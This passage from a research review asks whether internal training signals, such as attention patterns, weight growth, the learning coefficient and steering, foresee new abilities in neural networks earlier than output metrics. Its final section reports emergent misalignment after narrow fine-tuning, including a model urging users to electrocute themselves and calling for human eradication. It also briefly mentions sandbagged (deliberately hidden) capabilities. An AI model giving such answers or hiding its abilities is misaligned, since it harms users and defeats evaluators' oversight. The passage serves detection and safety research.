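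Xu found a similar reversal between tasks. One measure was the share of the weights' movement during training that lay along a single direction. On Dyck, this share began to fall at step 600 in a run that generalized at step 2,900. On SCAN, it was still rising when the network generalized. Xu also used a different kind of transformer for each task, so either the task or the design could have caused the difference.

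### What weights and gradients add to the loss curve

None of these grokking studies tested how much an internal measure improves a forecast that already uses the loss. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, tested this for ordinary image classifiers. They trained 23,788 networks for up to 15 epochs, varying the learning rate and other settings, and tried to predict the final results from the first five epochs. They chose many settings near the border between success and failure, where prediction is harder.

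The baseline forecast used the training loss and training accuracy from each epoch. A second forecast added two internal measures: how consistently the gradient pointed in the same direction from batch to batch, and how much the weights had grown since the start of training. The comparison used the same divisions of the data into training and test runs for both forecasts.

The table shows how much adding the internal measures improved the forecasts. Forecasts of final test accuracy are measured by R², and AUROC is used for two yes-or-no forecasts: whether a run would finish in the better half of its group and whether training would fail. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

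| Network and images | Gain in R² | Gains in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | 0.016 and 0.021 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.005 and 0.010 |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.002 and 0.004 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.030 | 0.009 and 0.010 |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.004 and 0.006 |
| Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 0.002 and 0.003 |

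All 18 confidence intervals exclude zero, so the internal measures contained information that these loss and accuracy curves lacked. Its value varied considerably. Using it reduced the average error in predicted final accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but Naik and colleagues consider the gains for the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST too small to matter in most practical settings.

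Some of the internal measures' benefit may come from information the researchers already had. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding four training settings to the loss and accuracy curves reduced the average error from about 7.5 percentage points to 4.0, a larger reduction than the internal measures gave. The settings were the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether the network used batch normalization, another way of rescaling activations. The learning rate strongly affects how fast weights grow, so the internal measures could partly be a proxy for it. A stricter test would include the settings in both forecasts and measure what the weights and gradients add.

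The behavioral baseline was also fairly limited, with one training loss and one training accuracy per epoch (ten numbers after five epochs) and no loss on held-out images. A held-out loss could show overfitting that the training loss doesn't show, and a loss recorded at every step could show instability that an average over an epoch smooths away. Adding either to the baseline might have produced some of the improvement that came from the gradients and weights.

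The study also measures how well the first few epochs predict the final result. It doesn't measure lead time, which is whether the internal measures would have identified a failing run sooner than the loss, and by how much. Testing that would require fixing a false-alarm rate, applying both forecasts after every epoch, and comparing when each first flagged the runs that later failed.

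## Attention structure and new abilities in language-model pretraining

Unlike a small network trained on one arithmetic task, a language model picks up many skills at different times during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Its loss averages over all of them. The best-known internal precursors are patterns in attention heads, which select the other tokens a model draws on. How much warning they give depends on the ability. Heads that copy patterns from the context form at about the same time as the ability they support. Heads that follow grammar form before accuracy on a grammar test rises, but the ordinary loss drops as they form. Heads that look up facts form while the loss on those facts is still flat, so they are the clearest case of an internal change that comes before a continuous metric moves.

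### Induction heads

An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it and raises that token's logit. This requires another head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head uses that information to find the positions right after earlier copies of the current token.

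*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and scored their attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. It also tracked the context score, the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. Until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 lower, which makes the right token roughly 1.5 times as probable at the later position. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when the small bump in the ordinary loss also appears.

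The experiments give good evidence that induction heads produce the gain from context, at least in small models. One-layer models, which can't form the two-step circuit, never gained much from context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models did gain, and deeper models gained earlier. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the gain, from the start of the window onward. This last result also suggests that the heads give little early warning, because if they improve predictions as soon as they form, the loss on late tokens falls at the same time.

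The timing data could not have shown whether the heads formed shortly before the context score changed. Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the score's rate of change and then observed that the heads formed inside it. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so the heads and the score could have changed in either order between two neighboring checkpoints.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in timing in a smaller experiment, where a transformer had to choose the correct one of two labels by consulting examples in its context. Its accuracy and loss stayed at chance level until the loss suddenly fell to nearly zero. Induction strength, the attention to the correct label minus the attention to the incorrect one, rose as the loss fell. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually develop induction-like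 behavior and their combined effect produces the sharp change. Monitoring single heads might then give earlier warning, but because their contributions largely add up, the logit of the correct answer may also start to rise gradually.

The previous-token head is a better candidate for a warning because the circuit can't work until it forms. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that previous-token heads formed one training stage before induction heads in a two-layer language model. Howe's alarm for copying tracked the previous-token head, which explains its long lead time and its false alarms.

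Developers may be able to predict some of the timing without looking inside the model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. A developer could measure this time in short-context runs and expect it to be about four times as long when the context length doubles. The result comes from a minimal task and a modified transformer, so it may not carry over to ordinary text.

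### Grammar in the attention patterns

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads link words mostly to their grammatical neighbors, such as an adjective to the noun it describes. To measure this, the researchers took the word that a head linked most strongly to a given word as the head's guess at which word the given word depends on. They then recorded how often the best head for each type of grammatical relation guessed correctly.

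Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is correct ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher score. A sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its words when each is hidden in turn. They defined the onset of each curve as the point where its slope increases most.

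In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score spiked as the drop began, then leveled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy started rising during the second part of the drop and was 74% by step 100,000. The attention score therefore led grammar accuracy by less than about 10,000 steps, and it did not lead the loss. Someone watching only the loss would have seen a large change just as early, but would not have known that it involved grammar.

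Chen and colleagues checked whether scoring each pair as right or wrong had created the jump in BLiMP. They replaced accuracy with *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the relative probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences, and the jump remained. This shows that the jump is real, but the attention score's lead could still be shorter on a more sensitive metric. The ratio barely changes while the model gives the wrong sentence a much higher probability. If the difference in log-probability improves from −6 to −3, the ratio only rises from 0.002 to 0.047. The average difference in log-probability would show such progress clearly, so comparing its onset with that of the attention score would be a stricter test.

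The researchers also intervened on the attention patterns during training by adding a loss term that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows the results at step 100,000.

| Attention to grammatical neighbors | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

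Penalizing the attention structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammar accuracy. When Chen and colleagues changed when the structure appeared, grammatical ability still emerged after it. The order therefore seems dependable, but a model's attention score is a poor indicator of its level of ability. Rewarding the structure did not improve grammar accuracy at step 100,000, and it made the loss much worse. Across 25 public BERT models trained from different random seeds, the attention score did not correlate with either grammar accuracy or loss.

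The penalized runs also show how an alarm based on the loss could mislead. In these runs, the loss turned sharply downward at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary runs, apparently because the model had begun to use more distant words in the text. No clear jump in grammar followed. An alarm based on the attention score would have avoided this false alarm, but the comparison unfairly favors that score because the penalty acts directly on the attention weights used to compute it. Training on text with scrambled word order would be a more neutral control, because the loss could still fall while there was little grammar to learn.

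### Fact recall during a flat loss

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers on invented biographies. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned facts about 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Each test sentence described a person in wording the model had not seen for that person, so the model could not succeed by reciting a memorized sentence.

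The main behavioral metric was the attribute loss, the cross-entropy on the words that state an attribute. A model that has learned which answers are possible but nothing about individual people can only guess, so its loss is the logarithm of the number of options, or 5.3 for a choice among 200 universities. For the lists that Zucchet and colleagues used, this guessing level averages about 6.8 over the six attributes. The model reached it quickly and stayed there for a long time before the loss began to fall. Because the attribute loss is continuous, the plateau cannot be an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

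Zucchet and colleagues found signs of a recall circuit forming during the plateau in two ways. They first measured where the model's attention goes when it has to produce the first word of an attribute. Early in training, little of it went to the person's name, but that share rose throughout the plateau.

The second was an experiment called attention patching. They saved checkpoints of one model, restarted training from the original random weights, and forced the new model to use the attention patterns of a saved checkpoint. Patterns from later in the plateau let the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. This is good evidence that the attention patterns matter for learning the facts, but using attention patching as a warning method would require training a new model for every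 checkpoint.

The lead has no single length because Zucchet and colleagues set no threshold for when the circuit counts as formed. It can't be longer than the plateau, whose duration grows almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. This suggests that a developer could forecast the plateau's duration from loss curves alone, by measuring it with 8,000 and 16,000 people and extrapolating to 64,000. The forecast would have to account for how often each person appears, because the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

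A different output measure might also have moved during the plateau. If the model had begun attending to names before it could recall the facts, swapping one name for another might have changed its predictions even while the average loss stayed at the guessing level. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the model began to make confident wrong guesses about people absent from the training data only shortly after the plateau. If names had strongly affected its predictions earlier, those guesses should have appeared earlier too. This makes fact recall a stronger case for internal measurement than grammar, though the attention curves come from a single run and nobody knows how often they would rise without fact recall following.

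### Abrupt learning that the average loss hides

The invented biographies isolate one skill, but ordinary text mixes many. The simplest way to separate them is to track the loss on each token instead of the average. This requires only the model's output probabilities. Barez and colleagues describe a study that did this for a million held-out tokens over five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and did so at consistent points across runs.

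Even the loss on one token can depend on several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to separate them. POLCA divides each change in a token's loss among different directions in which the weights moved. For a small step, each direction's part is approximately the slope of the loss along that direction times the distance the weights moved along it. POLCA also corrects for curvature. Ignoring curvature, if the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions with slopes of −2 and +2, the parts are −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel and leave the token's loss unchanged.

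POLCA chooses the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. It then adds up each token's changes along one direction over training and groups tokens whose totals follow similar curves.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to recover the skill of carrying a 1 from one column to the next. The table shows the highest share of carry-related tokens in any one group, and the share of groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had flattened.

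| Curves used to form the groups | Largest share of carries | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The output-only curves separated the digit positions well but did not isolate carrying. POLCA had an advantage because it forms a new set of groups for each of dozens of directions, and the table reports only the best group. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because one of the two leading directions gave a group in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA also found groups of tokens that matched grammatical constructions. Some of these groups showed sudden changes along one direction while the tokens' ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

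POLCA starts from a behavioral metric, the loss, but decomposes it using gradients, the movement of the weights and the curvature of the loss surface, all of which are internal. It is also a tool for studying finished runs, since it takes its directions from checkpoints throughout training and discards any along which the average loss did not fall between the first and last checkpoints. A sudden change along one direction need not be followed by a change in behavior, because movement along other directions can cancel it. To turn POLCA into a warning system, researchers would have to choose the directions from early checkpoints alone and show that breakthroughs along them predict later changes in the outputs.

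### Measures of the whole network

Attention scores for grammar or names work only if someone knows what to look for. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is a more general measure. It describes how freely a network's weights can vary without raising the loss. Near a minimum, the weight settings with a loss within *ε* of the lowest value occupy some volume. As *ε* shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly as *ε* to the power *λ*, apart from a logarithmic factor, and *λ* is the LLC.

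With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the loss stays within *ε* over a range of 2*ε*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, the range is 2*ε*^(1/4) and *λ* is 1/4. Making *ε* 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. A lower LLC therefore means a flatter minimum, with more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. In a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weight settings near the current ones and measuring the average rise in loss. The definition strictly applies only at a minimum, so estimates made during training are approximations.

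Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages, using each plateau in the LLC curve as a boundary. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and common longer sequences in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when the model also began to benefit much more from context.

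The stages matched recognizable changes, but this does not show that the LLC gives earlier notice than a behavioral metric. An observer could follow the first two stages from outputs alone, by comparing the model's predictions with how often tokens occur together in the text. The stage boundaries are also hard to identify during a run. Hoogland and colleagues found them by smoothing the whole LLC curve and looking for places where its slope was close to zero. Someone watching live would have to wait for later checkpoints to tell a real plateau from a random pause.

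Simpler internal measures sometimes work as well as the LLC. In an informal replication on small networks that grok, the LLC and the size of the weights followed such similar curves that the person who ran it concluded they measure basically the same thing there. But the two can differ in more complex networks, and Hoogland and colleagues found that standard measures of curvature did not show the clear stage boundaries in a second transformer, which they trained on linear regression problems. The LLC may therefore be worth the extra computation only in some settings.

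Barez and colleagues describe a refinement that computes the LLC for one attention head at a time. Heads with the same function follow similar curves, which helped researchers find a previously undocumented circuit. This reduces the need to know in advance which structure to look for. However, the estimates take a lot of compute, and researchers have so far made them only on toy models.

Another general measure applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. Researchers recorded which experts the training examples passed through at each layer during a single pass over the pretraining data. The routes were irregular and specific to each example at first, but became more consistent between layers and more similar across examples, even after the training loss on those examples had leveled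 off. Two scores that measure these changes tracked performance on benchmarks in mathematics, common sense, programming and specialized knowledge.

These scores take little extra compute because they use routing choices the model already makes, while the usual evaluation requires instruction tuning followed by benchmark tests. But a flat training loss is a weak baseline, as it was for modular addition. The log-probability of the correct benchmark answers would be a stronger one, and it also needs no instruction tuning. Even if the routing scores track performance, they may not predict it, since any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate. To count as an early warning, the scores would have to turn upward before the benchmark log-probabilities do.

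### Forecasts made in advance

Barez and colleagues cite the grammar and fact-recall experiments as evidence that internal signals can appear early enough to be useful, but their objection that nearly all such evidence is retrospective applies to both. The measurements could in principle be taken during training, but the researchers did not decide what would count as a warning before seeing the results. Barez and colleagues raise the same objection to the LLC, which researchers have used to match transitions to known events afterward but not to predict a transition.

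Fixing the analysis in advance can expose problems that a retrospective study might miss. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained 30-million-parameter transformers to answer questions by following chains of relations in an invented world. In the version with English-like sentences, the model took 13,055 epochs to master three-step questions and then only 8 more to master four-step ones. During those 13,055 epochs, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step questions right. This pattern might suggest that the model's ability to follow longer chains had been developing before it showed in its answers.

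Lam-Muir planned to look for such development with linear probes that predict the eventual answer from the model's activations on questions it still gets wrong. The probes were right 5.6% of the time, versus 2.5% for random guessing and 4.8% for guessing from answer frequencies. In a version with abstract symbols instead of sentences, they were right 10.2% of the time, versus 4.6% for answer frequencies. The activations therefore held some information about answers the model was not yet giving. But the baselines did not include the model's own output probabilities, which might also have slightly favored the right answer.

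The next step was to track the probes' accuracy over training, but a check of the data showed that this would not work. The test excludes a question once the model answers it correctly, so the set of questions changes with the ability under study. Probe accuracy could fall just because the test no longer included the best-represented questions. No question stayed eligible for the whole stage, and Lam-Muir reported that the curve could not be estimated rather than relaxing the eligibility rules. A continuous behavioral metric avoids this problem because the log-probability of the right answer can be computed on the same questions before and after the model learns them.

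Some forecasts in pretraining are made before the event, and not all of them need internal measurements. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to use smaller models and early checkpoints of a large model's own run to predict whether it will memorize a particular passage. Howe, by contrast, used an internal measure to successfully forecast copying in new configurations.

The invented biographies could be used in a similar test for fact recall. Researchers could set thresholds for attention to names and for the attribute loss, then train new models on biographies of different numbers of people so that the plateau ended at different times. In control runs, they could give each person new random attributes in every biography, leaving no lasting facts to learn. If attention to names also rose in those runs, the rise would not indicate that recall was approaching.

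## An image generator whose ability ordinary prompts miss

A test score can also stay low because the prompts fail to elicit an ability the network already has. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators to draw colored shapes. By altering a generator's internal activations, they got it to draw a new combination of color and size about 2,000 training steps before ordinary prompts worked. But exaggerated prompts, which require no access to the network's internals, worked about as early.

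### The missing combination

The generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. Each prompt was a list of four numbers: the amounts of red, green and blue, and the size. Each training image was 32 pixels on a side and showed one circle at a random position. Park and colleagues made 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and left out small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a generator had to combine a size and a color that never appeared together in its training images.

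A separate network, which made no errors on real test images, classified the color and size of each generated image. A generated circle counted as correct only if it was both small and blue.

Generators learned a feature sooner when it made a bigger difference to the image. Park and colleagues call the size of this difference concept signal. When the sizes differed a lot and the colors only a little, a generator asked for a small blue circle first drew small red ones, getting the size right but copying the color from the training images. The main experiment used a similarly faint color contrast, with RGB values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for ordinary blue and (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) for ordinary red.

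### Three ways to ask for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues tested checkpoints from five runs in three ways. First, they used the ordinary prompt. Second, they asked for a stronger blue than the training images contained, which they call overprompting. They tried five color settings, from ordinary blue to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the best score. Since the ordinary prompt was one of the five, overprompting could hardly score worse than the ordinary prompt alone.

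The third was a change to the embedding, the vector the network converts the prompt into. The researchers added a multiple of a "blue" direction to it and subtracted a multiple of a "large" direction, trying four strengths for each.

| Method | What it changes | First reliable success | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | nothing | about step 8,000 | some of 5 |
| Exaggerated prompt | color values in the prompt | about step 6,000 | 5 of 5 |
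| Internal intervention | embedding of the prompt | about step 6,000 | 5 of 5 |

The intervention therefore revealed the ability about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts did, and at roughly the same time as exaggerated prompts. Better prompting closes the whole gap, as far as these rounded figures can show. Park and colleagues describe the timings of the intervention and exaggerated prompts as approximately equal in their results, but as "the exact same time" in their discussion. Their data support only the first description, because they don't list the step at which each run first succeeded under each method, and a difference of a few hundred steps could go unnoticed.

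The lead time is undefined in the runs where ordinary prompts kept failing. Either method would have raised a false alarm in those runs if used to forecast the response to ordinary prompts, but would have been right in all five runs if used to forecast what a determined user could get out of the generator.

A second experiment did not use the intervention. The generators learned shapes and colors, but half of the training prompts for red triangles omitted the color, which made it harder to learn that triangles can be blue. All five runs reliably drew blue triangles after about 1,000 steps when given exaggerated prompts, but three of the five still failed after 2,000 steps when given ordinary ones.

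The comparison would be most informative on CelebA, a public collection of face photographs, but Park and colleagues don't report it there. They trained a generator on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then asked for women with hats. Ordinary prompts never worked in 2 million steps, and the generator mostly drew women without hats. An intervention on the embedding began to work at around step 500,000. The prompts were again lists of numbers, so the researchers could have exaggerated them too, but they report only the intervention and the ordinary prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the internal method had any advantage over a stronger prompt.

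### A turn in the ordinary outputs

Even the images from ordinary prompts showed a sign of the change at about step 6,000. Park and colleagues averaged the classifier's probabilities for color and size over many generated images and plotted one against the other at each checkpoint. The path first headed toward small red circles, then turned sharply toward small blue ones at about the step where the intervention and the exaggerated prompts began to work. This turn was not obvious from the loss on the trained combinations or from the accuracy curve.

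The plot uses only generated images, so it is a behavioral metric, and a continuous one. But it requires knowing which two features to score, and confirming the turn during a live run would take a few more checkpoints, which would use up some of the 2,000 steps.

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), a theoretical follow-up, shows that in a simplified network the loss on the untrained combination can fall, rise and fall again early in training, and confirms the effect in diffusion models. A warning triggered by the first fall in that loss could therefore come well before the network has learned to combine the features.

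### Did the intervention reveal the ability or supply it?

The best evidence that the ability was already in the network is that the same methods failed on earlier checkpoints. If adding the blue direction were enough by itself, it should have worked at step 3,000 too, so something in the network had to change before the methods could work.

The intervention could still be supplying part of the ability. Park and colleagues define a capability as being able to produce the new combination under some form of prompting or intervention, so by their definition a success is enough to show the capability. A stricter reader might want the network to draw the right color from an ordinary prompt, and a partly trained network could fail to do that in a simple way.

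Suppose that, for small circles, the generator moves only a fraction *g* of the way from red to the requested color. If color is measured as the blue value minus the red value, ordinary red is −0.2, ordinary blue is 0.2 and the most exaggerated blue is 0.9. The ordinary prompt then produces a color of −0.2 + 0.4*g*, and the exaggerated one −0.2 + 1.1*g*. If the classifier labels anything above zero as blue, the exaggerated prompt succeeds once *g* passes 0.18, and the ordinary prompt once *g* passes 0.5. At *g* = 0.3, the generator would only be responding weakly to the requested color, but it would seem to have a hidden ability because the exaggerated prompt makes up for the weak response.

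In that case, the average color of the circles drawn from ordinary prompts would have drifted toward blue from the start, and measuring it would have given an earlier warning than any of the three methods. Park and colleagues argue instead that the ability appears suddenly, even under intervention. A sudden jump in *g* to a value between 0.18 and 0.5 would fit their results too. Plotting the circles' color at each checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities.

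Interpretability researchers have a related worry that interventions can change a network's output through a pathway the network wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) studied activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's activations from one input to another and watch the output change. The copied direction can mix a component that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but normally stays almost constant. Patching then uses the variation in the first to switch on the second. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) answers that such effects are normal results of how networks spread information across many neurons, and that calling them illusions would also rule out good explanations.

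The disagreement continues. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accepts that some unnatural activations are harmless, but warns that others trigger behavior through pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that keeping the intervention small doesn't always prevent this, because even a change no larger than the natural difference between two inputs can activate a dormant pathway.

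Exaggerated prompts are open to much the same doubt. They specify colors outside the training range, so they too can produce activations that never occurred in training. Park and colleagues also built the blue direction for their intervention by embedding the most exaggerated blue prompt, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Because both methods use that prompt, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be.

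But the doubt matters less for a prompt. Whatever pathway an exaggerated prompt takes, the unmodified network produced the image from an input that any user could type. If the image were dangerous, it would be dangerous whether or not the network "had" the ability beforehand. An output that appears only when someone edits the activations is a risk mainly where people can edit them, as with openly released models.

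Fine-tuning raises the question more sharply because it changes the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. That would also help explain why fine-tuning small models can forecast the abilities of larger ones. The review says that predicting which abilities prompting or fine-tuning could bring out is still an unsolved problem.

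### Why ability and response come apart

Park and colleagues attribute the delay to learning in two stages. In their account, the generator first learns to vary color and size independently, and only later learns to connect ordinary prompts to the internal representations that control color and size. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a given situation.

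To test this, they took the module that embeds the prompt from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier checkpoints. If the rest of the network were ready by step 6,000, ordinary prompts should then work from that step. They did in some runs but not in others. Where the swap worked, it is arguably better evidence than the blue direction, since the prompt was ordinary and the embedding came from a trained module. But it cannot serve as a warning, because the final module doesn't exist until training ends.

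Classifier-free guidance, a common technique, strengthens a prompt's effect by amplifying the difference between the noise the network predicts in an image with the prompt and without it. It helped with small blue circles only after the turn in the plot, which is consistent with the first stage.

None of these experiments measures the network's internal state without changing it. A workshop paper from the same project, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), suggests one way to do so, by measuring how well the embeddings separate the concepts. The most direct test of early warning would be to check whether that measure rises before exaggerated prompts succeed.

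Tests of language models can similarly miss what the models are able to do. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that more demanding test formats lowered scores in analogy, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar. Scores fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. An early checkpoint has also had less training, so a demanding test may understate its ability more than a later checkpoint's. Any internal signal would then seem to appear further ahead of the ability than it does.

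### Steering and prompting during language-model training

In language models, the usual intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it writes. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied steering to successive checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, by which time the model could already express anger when prompted, so steering gave no early warning of that ability.

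The researchers found the direction for an emotion by comparing activations on short scenarios that involved it with activations on scenarios that involved a different emotion. This doesn't require the model to write anything angry, so steering could in principle have worked first. The size of the delay is uncertain, though, because they lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, which is itself a form of elicitation. They also used the same steering strength for every checkpoint, and a strength that suits the final model may not suit an earlier one.

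Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, corrected for that by scaling the push to the typical size of each checkpoint's activations, which changed substantially during training. They tested 17 checkpoints of another 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, on four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor. Steering worked as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, though humor had barely emerged by the end. The models, traits and methods differ too much to say how much of the contrast with CrystalCoder comes from the scaling.

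This early success gives no earlier warning than prompting, because the method depends on prompting. Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character with the trait, had the model continue the text, and kept the continuations that a second model judged coherent and in character. The steering direction was the average activation on those continuations minus the average on continuations about a character with the opposite trait. If no prompted text passes the judge, there is no direction to test. They acknowledge that the representation may form earlier without their method being able to detect it.

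Directions from checkpoints where few prompted continuations passed could steer as strongly as directions from later checkpoints. How often prompting worked also depended heavily on the prompt's format. For the evil trait, 72% of outputs passed when the prompt described the character, 28% when it asked for a story and 14% when it set up a dialogue. A researcher who used the dialogue prompt as the behavioral baseline could easily find a lead for the internal measure that would disappear with the description prompt.

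*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers one theory of why the two methods might agree. It models in-context learning and activation steering as ways to shift the same internal belief about what kind of text to produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed how the model's behavior responded to additional examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. If that holds at earlier checkpoints, enough examples in the prompt could often substitute for steering. The evidence from finished models is mixed. On a benchmark of deliberately hidden abilities, prompting and fine-tuning could bring the abilities out but steering could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes that result.

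Moskvoretskii and colleagues' materials would allow a more direct test. The researchers applied directions from early checkpoints to later models, and the directions still worked. The new test would apply a late direction to checkpoints where prompting still fails, to see whether the network can respond to it before any prompt succeeds. The control would be a random direction of the same size. The prompts tested should include the best available, such as several worked examples or, for models that reason in writing, the first lines of the reasoning.

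## Misalignment that spreads after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause misaligned behavior on unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash quickly and called for human eradication. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

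Several studies report internal changes during narrow fine-tuning, and some of these seem to come before the harmful answers. But nearly all the studies compare the internal change with the rate of harmful answers, which is a thresholded metric.

### How researchers score the rate

Researchers usually measure this misalignment by sampling a model's answers to open-ended questions and having a second language model judge them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, for example, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

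The cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned can hide a large change. If fine-tuning lowered the alignment score of every answer from 90 to 45, the misalignment rate would still be zero. The average of the scores the judge already gave would show the drop. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rate also depends on the choice of questions and judge, and that it can count a general loss of ability as misalignment.

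Small rates are also hard to measure. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same eight questions aren't independent, because answers to one question tend to resemble each other.

Alignment can be measured with a continuous metric, although calibrating one is difficult. Rao and colleagues write that alignment by definition lacks a metric that is continuous, smooth and calibrated, but Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used a continuous one in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They tested three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They paired each of 69 questions with a fixed aligned answer and a fixed misaligned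 one, then subtracted the aligned answer's average log-probability per token from the misaligned answer's.

On ten questions set aside for validation, fine-tuning raised this margin by about 0.29 per token in all three models. If both answers were 100 tokens long, that would multiply the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by about four trillion. Because the full change is so large, a much smaller one could be detectable early, while sampled answers still look normal. On nine other questions, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 39% to 51% of the time, and their average margin was close to zero.

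The margin has weaknesses as an early warning. All the fixed answers came from the medical model, so part of the increase may reflect that model's style. Haseeb and Tahir also caution that the margin doesn't directly estimate how often a model will write misaligned answers. They measured it only before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show when it began to rise.

### A monitor that estimates the current rate

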